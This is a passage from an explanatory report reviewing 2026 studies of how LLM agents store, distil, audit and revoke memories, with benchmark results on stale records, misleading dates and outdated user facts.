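In AgentDriver, the performance gap between the agent using its real memory and the one using corrected paths widened over time under "add all" and coarse selection. The gap narrowed under strict selection, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent with its own checked paths slightly outperformed the one with perfect paths. But strict selection needs the right answer to every task, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. It also leaves the agent just as likely to follow precedents, even though it improves them.

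### What to delete

Some records are of little use even when they are correct. A search program may rate "How many patients were admitted last year?" and "How many admissions were there last year?" as almost identical, but they need different code because a patient admitted twice counts once in the first and twice in the second. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for records that are repeatedly retrieved for similar-looking tasks but don't lead to similar outputs. The agent then has to rely on its own reasoning, and the record has displaced a more useful one.

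The experiments tested two ways of removing records. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. History-based deletion removes records based on how well the agent performed when it used them. For EHRAgent with the strict checker, this method deletes a record once the agent has used it several times with an average success rate of 70% or less.

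| Deletion policy, with strict selection | EHRAgent accuracy | Records left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| Periodic | 39.0% | 302 |
| History-based | 42.7% | 784 |
| Both | 42.9% | 248 |

The records that history-based deletion removed were about as similar to the new tasks as those it kept, but their outputs were less similar to the new outputs, which fits the account of misaligned replay. The policy needs a good judge, however, because history-based deletion lowered the network-traffic agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did the scoring, apparently because its scores led to the deletion of useful examples.

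History-based deletion resembles the missing revise step, but it acts late. A record that helps on 20 tasks in a row and then stops working must fail nine times before its average drops below 70%. EHRAgent also reads four records at once, and each gets the same credit or blame for the result.

Xiong and colleagues also tested their policies under a change of tasks. They grouped the queries for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three clusters by similarity and ran the clusters one after another, so that the typical task changed abruptly twice. Performance stayed close to that of an agent given the tasks in mixed order. AgentDriver with strict selection did slightly better than it did in mixed order. EHRAgent did worse with history-based deletion alone than with both history-based and periodic deletion.

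This result is encouraging, but the experiment changed only the mix of tasks. The right answer to each question stayed the same, so a record that was correct at the start was still correct at the end. The experiment doesn't show what an agent does with memories that have become false.

### When the examples come from another task

An agent may also have no close precedent to follow. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) examined this with ReAct, a widely used prompting method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. A ReAct prompt normally contains a couple of worked examples chosen by a person. The usual explanation for ReAct's success is that the written thoughts help the model reason.

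Bhambri and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves through a house and handles objects. It has six kinds of task, such as putting an object somewhere or heating it before putting it there. The original ReAct prompts always took their two examples from the same kind of task as the query. The researchers replaced one or both with examples from another kind of task.

| Model | Both examples from the same kind of task | One from another kind | Both from another kind |
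| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% |

One relevant example was often enough, but without any, all five models almost always failed. Replacing the thoughts in the examples with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath had much less effect. It left GPT-3.5-Turbo at 30% and raised both versions of GPT-4 to 36.6%, although Claude Opus fell to 30%. The actions in the examples seem to have mattered more than the reasoning around them.

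An example also teaches the model which commands the game accepts, so a model that has only seen objects being put down may not know the command for heating one. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-Instruct also did worse when the example contained every kind of action it needed. Its success rate at putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0% when the example showed an object being heated and then put somewhere. After seeing how to put away one object, it put away two only 9% of the time, compared with 52% with matching examples.

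Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving an approximate match from the prompt instead of planning. The data from these models fit that conclusion, but the models are old, and the GPT-4 and Claude results come from only 60 tasks each. In one of the experiments below, small models from 2025 and 2026 complete roughly half to four-fifths of ALFWorld tasks with no stored experience. The setups differ, but current models may no longer collapse when the examples don't match.

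### Turning records into lessons

Since a raw record helps mainly with similar tasks, many developers have the agent distil its records into general lessons. After a few kitchen tasks, it might write "pick up the object before trying to heat it". In this report's terms, the agent replaces records with stored conclusions. Many systems keep revising the file of lessons after every task, a process called consolidation.

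Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can make an agent worse even when all its experience is correct. Their main test uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as "the largest", with one of seven actions, such as "recolour".

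They took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model went through these puzzles one by one with the correct solutions in front of it, updating its lessons after each. After ten rounds it could solve only ten of the 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but in the results 54% is roughly the share it still solved.)

Some of this drop may come from how the puzzles were chosen. A model that solves a puzzle on one attempt can fail it on the next, so if puzzles are picked because the model solved them all, its score will tend to fall when it tries them again. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them on average without a memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. That 20-point loss is a better estimate of the harm, and it is much larger than the variation between runs,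 which was about five points.

### Finding the fault in the rewriting

The same puzzles and solutions gave different results depending on how the model processed them, so the experience did not cause the problem. When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons in a single pass over all 19 puzzles, it still solved 18 of them. In ten repetitions the gap was smaller, with 70.0% after a single pass and 55.8% after one-by-one updates.

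Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update to find out which part of the updating caused the damage. They gave it the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds after 400 updates.

| What the model does at each update | New puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrites its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, and sees the old ones but can't change them | 50.0% |
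| Adds and deletes lessons, but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved examples and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model solved 38.6%. Deletion helped, but the table suggests three sources of loss. Editing old lessons degrades them. Seeing old lessons also distorts new ones, since accuracy rises from 50% to 70% when the model can't see the old ones. Even a lesson written from scratch loses something, since 70% is still below the score for keeping the examples.

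The sizes of these effects are less certain than they look in the table. The three middle rows appear to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth two points. Hiding the old lessons also stopped helping when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one. With fewer updates, an early mistake has fewer chances to affect everything that follows, and the old lessons can help the model see where new material belongs.

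Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (fragments of words), lowered accuracy by less than four points, so length alone probably did little to confuse the model. Better instructions had a larger effect. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the score with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The improved prompt included instructions to treat a stored strategy as a tentative hint, work out the rule from the examples first, and ignore the strategy if the two conflict. So part of the recovery came from getting the agent to weigh its stored conclusion against the current puzzle.

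### How a good lesson goes bad

Zhang and colleagues found that the model often merged lessons from unrelated kinds of puzzle, even though it could tell the kinds apart when it had time to collect examples. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, the agent then misapplied lessons from one kind of task to a related kind, such as tasks that required cleaning an object before putting it away. If the agent saw only one narrow kind of puzzle, its lessons fit only those exact puzzles and failed on slight variations.

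A single bad lesson can do a lot of harm. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored procedure made the agent keep clicking through to the next page instead of buying anything. When Zhang and colleagues deleted that procedure, more purchases succeeded.

The pattern of early gains followed by decline also appeared in stronger models that had full control over their own memory and could inspect, revise and delete anything in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78% on the puzzles without a memory. With one, it rose to 80% and then fell to 68%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its score without a memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Noisy scores are bound to fall somewhat from their peak, because the peak is the luckiest score, but chance is a poor explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 22-point drop.

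Keeping records of past episodes usually worked better than distilling lessons from them. On ALFWorld, the small model GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 52% of the time without a memory and 91% of the time with logs of past episodes. With three published methods for distilling lessons, it scored 75%, 69% and 57%. Each log was a summary of a single episode, so the comparison is between keeping episodes separate and merging them. Distilled lessons scored higher in two of the comparisons on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 76% with lessons and at most 73% with logs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with lessons and at most 70% with logs.

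The evidence is less clear on whether agents should decide when to distil. When Zhang and colleagues let models choose between keeping a solved example and turning it into a lesson, the models mostly kept examples, and those examples accounted for nearly all of their improvement. But in a ten-run comparison, choosing clearly beat forced distillation only when the model updated after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%). With updates every 8 or 32 puzzles, forced distillation ended ahead.

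### Errors that outlive the rule

Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough to undo its harm, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose the delivery robot's memory contains the false rule "door B always sticks, so take the long way round". The robot follows the rule for a month, and the parcels arrive. Somebody then deletes the rule. When the robot next looks through its records for lessons, it finds dozens of successful deliveries by the long route and none through door B, so it concludes that it should take the long route.

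Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The faulty rule has been deleted from the agent's memory, but records of the behaviour it produced remain, and the agent derives the error from them again. Any other lessons already drawn from those records also remain. In error propagation, by contrast, the agent copies a faulty item that is still in its memory.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as harmful if the agent did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where it retrieved that lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from records made under a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would make both a lesson and the lessons derived from it look harmful. The paper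 doesn't report the number of lessons in each group.

### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

The alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but no lessons. When a task arrives, the agent can read similar records directly, extract patterns of action from successes, write a strategy based on successes, or write warnings based on failures. It uses anything it writes only for that task, then discards it.

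To choose among these methods, the agent looks up how each one did on up to ten similar past tasks. Each method gets a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks consulted, and n is the number of those on which the agent used this method. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the agent had to write guidance. The second term is larger for methods the agent has seldom tried. With ten past tasks, it is 0.54 for a method used on two of them and 0.27 for a method used on eight. The agent usually picks the method with the highest score, but sometimes chooses at random to keep exploring.

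With this approach, the agent draws conclusions at the start of a new task, when it knows what it needs them for, instead of at the end of the previous one. The conclusions may still not fit the current situation, because the printed prompts for writing guidance include the new instruction and the old records but not what the agent now sees. The agent gets a separate note to adapt the guidance to what it observes. An error can still return through the records, because the agent stores the actions it took under temporary guidance.

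Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. Each agent trained for ten rounds of 50 tasks. After each round, the researchers tested it on separate tasks with its memory frozen.

| What the agent keeps | Average of all nine settings | Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld | Gemma-4 on ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
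| Records | 53.5% | 41.6% | 51.7% |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 33.3% | 56.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 54.7% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions involve Google's Gemma-4. On ScienceWorld, keeping both records and lessons did 2.2 points better, a small difference given the 6.3-point spread between runs of Anti-Persistence. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent stores written reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0% against 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. Gemma-4 also did better on WebShop with records and lessons than with records alone, whereas adding lessons lowered the other two models' success rates in every setting. Gemma-4 may write better lessons or be less likely to follow bad ones.

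The overall comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding lessons, because Anti-Persistence also adapts its method to the task. In a narrower test, the agent wrote the same kind of guidance in both conditions but kept it afterwards in only one. It did better in all four settings when it discarded the guidance. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% without. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. Wang and colleagues did not run this test with Gemma-4, the model for which it would have been most interesting.

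Even though it writes fresh guidance, Anti-Persistence made the fewest calls to the language model on average. The difference was small, at about 9.3 calls per task compared with about 9.5 for agents that kept records, with or without lessons. Few calls aren't always a good sign. Llama-4-Scout with both records and lessons made only 1.15 calls per ScienceWorld task and succeeded 7.2% of the time, so it was probably giving up early.

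### The case for distilling

Records accumulate, and no agent can read all of them before every task. An agent can instead distill many pages of logs into a few lines of advice, and it has to do this only once. Anti-Persistence may repeat the same reasoning on each similar task, and a count of calls doesn't show how much text the model has to process when a single call includes up to five or six full episodes. Despite their results, Zhang and colleagues accept that storing episodes can't be the long-term solution.

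Selecting records can also keep a memory small, at least while somebody can judge them. EHRAgent became more accurate with only a quarter of its checked records. The network-traffic agent performed as well with 82 records as with 860.

The better argument for distilling lessons is that they transfer to new tasks. If raw examples help only with tasks that closely resemble them, an agent facing something new needs a more general lesson. The rule "Pick up the object before heating it" applies to an egg as well as a potato. Wang and colleagues tested the value of good advice on 30 AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of reusable skills in advance, with a correct rule in one and an incorrect rule for the same purpose in the other. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. A correct lesson can therefore help considerably,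 and the incorrect ones reduced this agent's total by only about one task.

The main obstacle is therefore the quality of the lessons, and a stronger model can partly overcome it. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson before it was stored, an agent with only lessons in its memory improved its success rate on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues permanently added the vetted lessons to the Anti-Persistence agent, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for either figure. If the result holds up, lessons that help an agent without records can still hurt one that has them.

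## When a stored claim contradicts what the agent sees

The experiments on records and lessons changed the tasks but not the facts. When facts change, the agent faces a different problem. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains "door B is open" but its camera now shows a closed door. The robot has to notice the conflict, conclude that the door is closed, and choose another route.

It can fail at any of these. It may never compare the entry with the image. It may notice the conflict and trust the log. Or it may conclude that the door is closed and still follow the route it planned earlier. All three failures end with the robot hitting the door, but each needs a different fix.

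### Notes about a frozen lake

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses a test called SpatialSTALE to separate noticing a contradiction from acting on it. The test is based on FrozenLake, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of ice. About a quarter of the cells are holes, and stepping into one ends the episode. The agent starts in one corner and has 50 moves to reach the opposite one.

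Each of the grid's 64 cells also has a note, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". Every note is correct at first. Then some of the ice melts and some of the holes freeze over, but a safe route always remains. At each step, a language model receives the whole current grid, with or without the notes, and picks one move.

The grid is always correct, so a model that read it perfectly would have no use for the notes. (By the door calculation, an agent should follow its log only while the log is more reliable than its camera.)

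In the main condition, the changes were clustered and left about nine of the 64 notes stale. Four models each attempted 50 lakes five times, receiving the grid as text. The table gives the share of episodes in which the model died, then the share in which it reached the goal. In the remaining episodes, it ran out of moves.

| Model | Raw notes | Notes after an audit | No notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
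| GPT-4o | 74.4% / 14.4% | 31.6% / 32.8% | 28.0% / 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% / 40.4% | 31.2% / 49.6% | 30.0% / 53.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% / 74.8% | 10.0% / 83.2% | 1.6% / 83.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% / 80.0% | 10.0% / 82.0% | 8.0% / 80.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with raw notes as with none. On one lake, a note marked cell (5,4) as safe after the ice there had melted, and GPT-4o walked into the hole on its ninth move. After the audit removed that note, GPT-4o went around the hole and reached the goal on move 26. With no notes at all, it avoided the holes but ran out of moves two steps from the goal.

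Without notes, GPT-4o ran out of moves in 43% of episodes, compared with 11% with raw notes. This partly explains why it died less often without notes, though it also reached the goal twice as often.

For the audit, the same model checks the notes before setting off. It receives the current grid and ten notes at a time, and labels each note stale or valid. A program then deletes the stale ones. Small batches seem to matter. When GPT-4o checked all 64 notes in a single query, it still died in 66.0% of episodes.

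### Short paths to death

When the models died, they died sooner with raw notes than with no notes. GPT-4o's fatal walks averaged 8.5 moves with raw notes and 12.7 without notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 7.8 and 16.1. Sun and Zhang conclude that the models followed stale notes straight into holes, while models without notes explored longer before dying.

The explanation is plausible, but a short fatal walk is weak evidence for it. The most direct route to the goal takes 14 moves, so an agent that followed it blindly would on average meet a randomly placed hole about halfway. Qwen3.6-Plus also shows the opposite pattern, dying after an average of 6.8 moves with raw notes and 4.4 with none, although it died too rarely for these averages to be reliable. Comparing death rates on the same lakes with and without notes gives better evidence that the notes caused deaths.

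### When the notes have nothing to add

The notes did less damage to models that were better at crossing the lake. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the gap between raw notes and no notes was four percentage points, a difference of ten deaths over 250 episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best without notes in all three conditions Sun and Zhang tried, including one with scattered changes and one in which the ice changed during the walk.

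The notes repeated what the grid already showed, except where they were wrong, so they could hardly help a model that read the grid well. A memory of something the agent can't currently see could help more, so this result doesn't show that strong models are better off without memory in general.

GLM-5.1's results call for some caution because, in every condition, its success rates were identical to three decimal places with no notes and with either kind of checked notes. That would be a surprising coincidence for three separate sets of 250 episodes.

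### Noticing without acting

The four models in the table were good at noticing stale notes when the grid came as text. Sun and Zhang scored the audits with F1, which is 1 when a model flags every stale note and no others, and falls with each miss or false alarm. All four averaged above 0.88. Two much smaller models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, averaged about 0.22 and 0.31.

To test whether spotting false notes more accurately would help GPT-4o, the researchers replaced its audit with perfect labels. Its success rate changed by no more than two percentage points in any condition. Even with every false note removed, GPT-4o often failed to cross a lake that it could see in full, because it still had trouble choosing moves.

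Sun and Zhang also argue that GPT-4o stepped into holes after the audit had deleted the false notes about them. They point out that the audits in those episodes all scored above 0.9. But an audit that finds eight of nine stale notes, with no false alarms, scores 0.94, and the note it missed may be the one about the hole GPT-4o stepped into. The experiment with perfect labels avoids this problem.

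### The same grid as a picture

When the models received the grid as a coloured image, their audit scores varied widely. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887, almost the same as with text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped by 0.13 and GPT-4o's by 0.60, while GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067.

GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of "safe" notes as stale when the cell had become a hole and 5.0% when it was still ice, so its judgements hardly depended on the picture. In one case it wrote that a dark hole was clearly light blue ice. It reported complete confidence every time, so discarding low-confidence judgements would have caught none of these errors.

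Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the notes overrode the image. But a model that couldn't make out the image would produce the same flat rates, because it could rely only on the notes. They did not ask GLM-5.1 about single cells without showing it any notes, which would help decide between these explanations.

A small trial of navigation by image makes the second explanation more plausible. GLM-5.1 reached the goal in none of 90 episodes without notes and in 16 of 90 with raw notes. GPT-4o's count rose from 4 to 12. If a model can hardly read the picture, mostly correct notes are a better source than the picture, even when following some of them is deadly. Auditing the notes against the picture gave no consistent benefit, as one would expect if the model has trouble reading the picture.

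### How current a note looks

On the lake, a stale note looked just like a correct one. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, varied the stale note's appearance. In one scenario, an agent has to go to a meeting. An official calendar entry gives Room B, and an outdated stored note gives Room A. The agent chooses among three answers, and the researchers rotate their order to cancel any preference for a position in the list.

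They use two measures. Stale-value reliance is the probability that the agent's action â is the outdated one:

reliance = P(â = a_stale)

Net harm is the change in accuracy relative to the no-memory baseline:

Δ_mem = accuracy with the memory − accuracy without it

A negative Δ_mem means the memory made the agent worse. The two measures can give different results, because an agent that was already guessing has little accuracy to lose.

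Hu and Ramachandran tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Given only the calendar entry, all four were right at least 98% of the time. The researchers then added a plain stale note and made it more convincing in three steps, for example by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. The table shows the stale-value reliance.

| Model size | Plain stale note | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
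| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The largest model always ignored the plain note and followed the most convincing one. At step 3, its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0, so Δ_mem was −1.00, the worst possible value.

In a further experiment, the researchers switched four features of the note on and off in all 16 combinations. Dating the note later than the calendar entry raised reliance on the note by 0.56 in the largest model and 0.26 in the smallest. A one-day gap was enough to produce this effect, and larger gaps added little. Removing the heading that labeled it as a note raised reliance in every model, by 0.23 to 0.39. Giving the note an official-sounding source raised reliance by only 0.11 to 0.14.

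In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly. They seem to have followed the false note because they understood its date, although Hu and Ramachandran point out that the models differ in other ways.

### When following the note is reasonable

Hu and Ramachandran describe all this as over-trust, but part of their evidence doesn't support that description. In half of their scenarios, the agent has no calendar to check. For instance, it has to book the user's usual airline, and the stored note is its only clue. Reliance on stale notes in these scenarios ranged from 0.92 to 1.00.

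An agent in that position has no reason to suspect the note. Its only alternative is to guess among three answers, so it should follow its notes whenever more than a third of them are still correct. Asking the user may work better when that's possible, but the agent couldn't do so in this test.

Letting the smallest model think before answering raised its reliance from 0.924 to 0.991, but the same objection applies. These scenarios had no calendar, so the increase may just mean that the model followed its only evidence more consistently.

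Cases where the note is newer than the calendar entry are harder to judge. If a calendar entry from Monday gives Room B and a note from Tuesday gives Room A, the meeting may well have moved, and a person might follow the note too. Whether that is a mistake depends on who writes the notes and how quickly the calendar changes. In the scenarios, the calendar is always right by definition, and its entry appeared under a heading that marked it as current context, but its older date suggested that it was out of date.

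The calendar entry was also fixed text in the prompt. An agent with a working calendar could check it again and get an answer more recent than any correctly dated note. The experiment therefore shows that a false date can mislead a model that reads dates well, but not that the model would ignore a fresh reading. False dates are a danger either way, because a faulty clock or anyone able to edit the notes could produce them.

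### Dates, labels and deletion

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting the same conflict. In the first, the stale and current items appeared side by side without labels. In the second, each item came with its source and date. In the third, someone had already removed the stale item.

| Model size | Unmarked | With source and date | Stale item removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
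| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Sources and dates helped every model, and the larger ones most. Removing the stale item worked almost perfectly, but something must first identify it, which is the hard part. The same models also followed a false date, so dates help only if they are accurate. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the stale note.

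The same problem occurs with documents. The smallest model followed a wrong item 62% of the time when the researchers presented it as a document and 31% of the time when they presented it as a memory. Stored claims and current observations are often passages in the same prompt, and a language model has to tell them apart by their headings and dates.

### Conflicts that nobody states

In the tests so far, the old claim and the new one concerned the same cell or room. The things people tell an assistant rarely conflict so directly. For example, a user might say that they enjoy cycling to work and, months later, mention a broken leg. A good assistant should then no longer suggest that they cycle to work tomorrow, even if they didn't mention cycling again.

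Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, placed 400 such conflicts in long simulated conversation histories, each with 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. In half of the conflicts, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the leg and the bicycle.

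Each conflict comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes they do and asks for related help, such as a bicycle maintenance plan. The third is an ordinary request, such as how to get to the office this week, and mentions neither cycling nor the injury. The questions roughly test whether the agent notices the change, holds to the new fact when a question assumes the old one, and acts on the new fact.

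In the table, the first figure in each pair is for conflicts about the same fact, and the second is for changes that undermine a different fact.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
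| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the plain models by a wide margin. It could usually identify that an old fact no longer held, but when a question assumed the old fact, it mostly answered as if it were still true. Every plain model in the table did worst on questions that assumed an outdated fact.

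Some of those failures are debatable. Someone with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for their bicycle, so a model that writes one as asked hasn't necessarily failed to account for the injury. Some of the conflicts are also uncertain. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, but they might be travelling.

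The marking is also strict. A language model judged the answers, with instructions to fail replies to the ordinary request that followed the old fact or were too vague. A vague reply is poor, but it isn't evidence that the model being tested relied on a stale memory. The judge agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

The agent often answered incorrectly even when its memory search returned the new statement. With LightMem, an existing memory system, the search returned the new evidence for about three-quarters of the direct and false-premise questions. Even with that evidence, the agent failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those with a false premise. LightMem had rarely updated the old entries. When a new statement arrived, the system found the conflicting entry 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing changes.

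### Deciding when the news arrives

CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, resolves the conflict when the new statement arrives. A language model examines old entries that the statement might affect, including entries on other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, replace its value, or mark it as stale or unknown. After a statement about an injury, for example, the model checks entries about commuting. When the agent later answers a question, it may rely only on entries that are still active.

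CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Most of the gain came from the direct and false-premise questions. But on ordinary requests, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. For conflicts about the same fact, the agent knew about the change in 91% of cases but gave suitable advice in about a third.

CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of the kinds of facts it can store about a user, so it may miss changes that don't fit the list. Its developers also built the benchmark. They drew up the list separately from the topics used to generate the benchmark, but both cover everyday personal facts, and more varied conversations would be a harder test.

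### Advice that rests on an unstated fact

An assistant can base advice on an outdated fact without mentioning it. Suppose a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, and the assistant lists walks near Seattle. The list doesn't include the claim that the user lives in Seattle, so a program that checks the answer's claims won't find a false one.

Sun and He (2026) measured this in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the checker. It found the stale assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions, all answers to questions with a false premise, and only 38% of answers to ordinary requests. Giving the checker examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the last figure to 13%.

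Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction, listing the facts about the user that have changed and checking whether the draft answer fits the current value of each. They define an answer as depending on a fact if changing the fact would change the substance of the answer. Testing that properly would mean altering the memory and regenerating the answer, so StateAuditor has a language model estimate the dependence instead.

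Before the system repairs a draft answer, a language model must propose two quotations from memory, one for the old fact and one for the new. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation matches a single memory entry and that the new fact's entry is later. If the pair passes, a model rewrites the draft to fit the new fact.

Sun and He tested this on all 400 STALE conflicts, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 writing the first drafts from a short selection of each history. The drafts scored 39.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2% isn't directly comparable, because Gemini received the whole history and a different model marked its answers. An earlier version of StateAuditor raised the score to 68.6%, and adding the quotation pairs raised it to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the pairs, reached 69.2%.

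The additional gain was mainly in acting. On ordinary requests, the new version corrected 53 of the earlier version's failures and introduced 6 new ones. On direct questions, it corrected 24 and introduced 32, so it was no better at noticing contradictions, and possibly slightly worse.

Checks like these can also find problems that aren't there. On a separate set of cases, the earlier version wrongly treated between 5% and 58% of valid facts as stale or otherwise invalid, depending on the type of case. The new version reduced false findings of staleness to 5% or less and still caught 87.5% of true changes. But it rewrote 80% of answers that contained no conflict, mostly by adding a question to the user, and the judges considered most of those questions unnecessary. A version that made repairs without asking questions rewrote only 3% of such answers and scored 72.3% on STALE.

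The code's check is also limited to whether both statements exist and come in the right order. It can't detect whether the second replaces the first. When Sun and He gave it 290 pairs in which the later statement did not replace the earlier one, it accepted all of them. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not improve accuracy.

### Revoking a memory

A simpler approach removes an old entry when evidence builds up against it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, file each memory under a key, which identifies what it is about. A key might stand for a user's seat preference, or for the software tool that works on a certain kind of file. The system counts how often later evidence has supported an entry (s) and how often it has contradicted it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as

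q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system revokes an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures to fall that low, so a second rule also revokes an entry if its recent success rate is below 34%, once at least three results are available. Revoked entries go into an archive, where people can still inspect them and later evidence can restore them.

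The main experiment had 50 runs of 160 tasks. Partway through each run, the tool that had worked stopped working and another took its place. During that phase, which lasted 40 tasks, an agent that kept every memory succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, an agent with no memory on 30.9%, and an agent with revocation on 95.0%. The agent with revocation failed on about two tasks, mostly at the start, before it had enough evidence against the old tool.

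Replacing each memory with the latest success didn't help. The agent that did this also scored 0.210, because the old entry stayed in place until a different tool succeeded, and it kept leading the agent to the wrong tool.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when memory is worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves a stale entry, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. Keeping everything does more harm than good if

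ξη > b

If an agent retrieves stale entries on 60% of tasks and follows them 80% of the time, its correct entries have to add more than 48 percentage points of accuracy to make the memory worthwhile. Revoking stale entries reduces how often the agent retrieves them. A better reasoner, which looks at the current evidence before acting, follows them less often.

The main experiment used no language model. A fixed program chose the tool, so the tendency to follow retrieved entries was built in. The result shows how stale entries affect an agent that follows them, but not how often a language model would follow them. A second version with real files and tools, also without a language model, gave almost the same numbers.

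In a test with changing user preferences, a version of revocation that tried out new entries before adopting them scored 0.910 overall. This was statistically indistinguishable from having no memory, so revocation made the memory harmless there but not useful. On questions about updated facts, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the answers, revocation scored 0.890, and simply keeping the latest value for each key did equally well.

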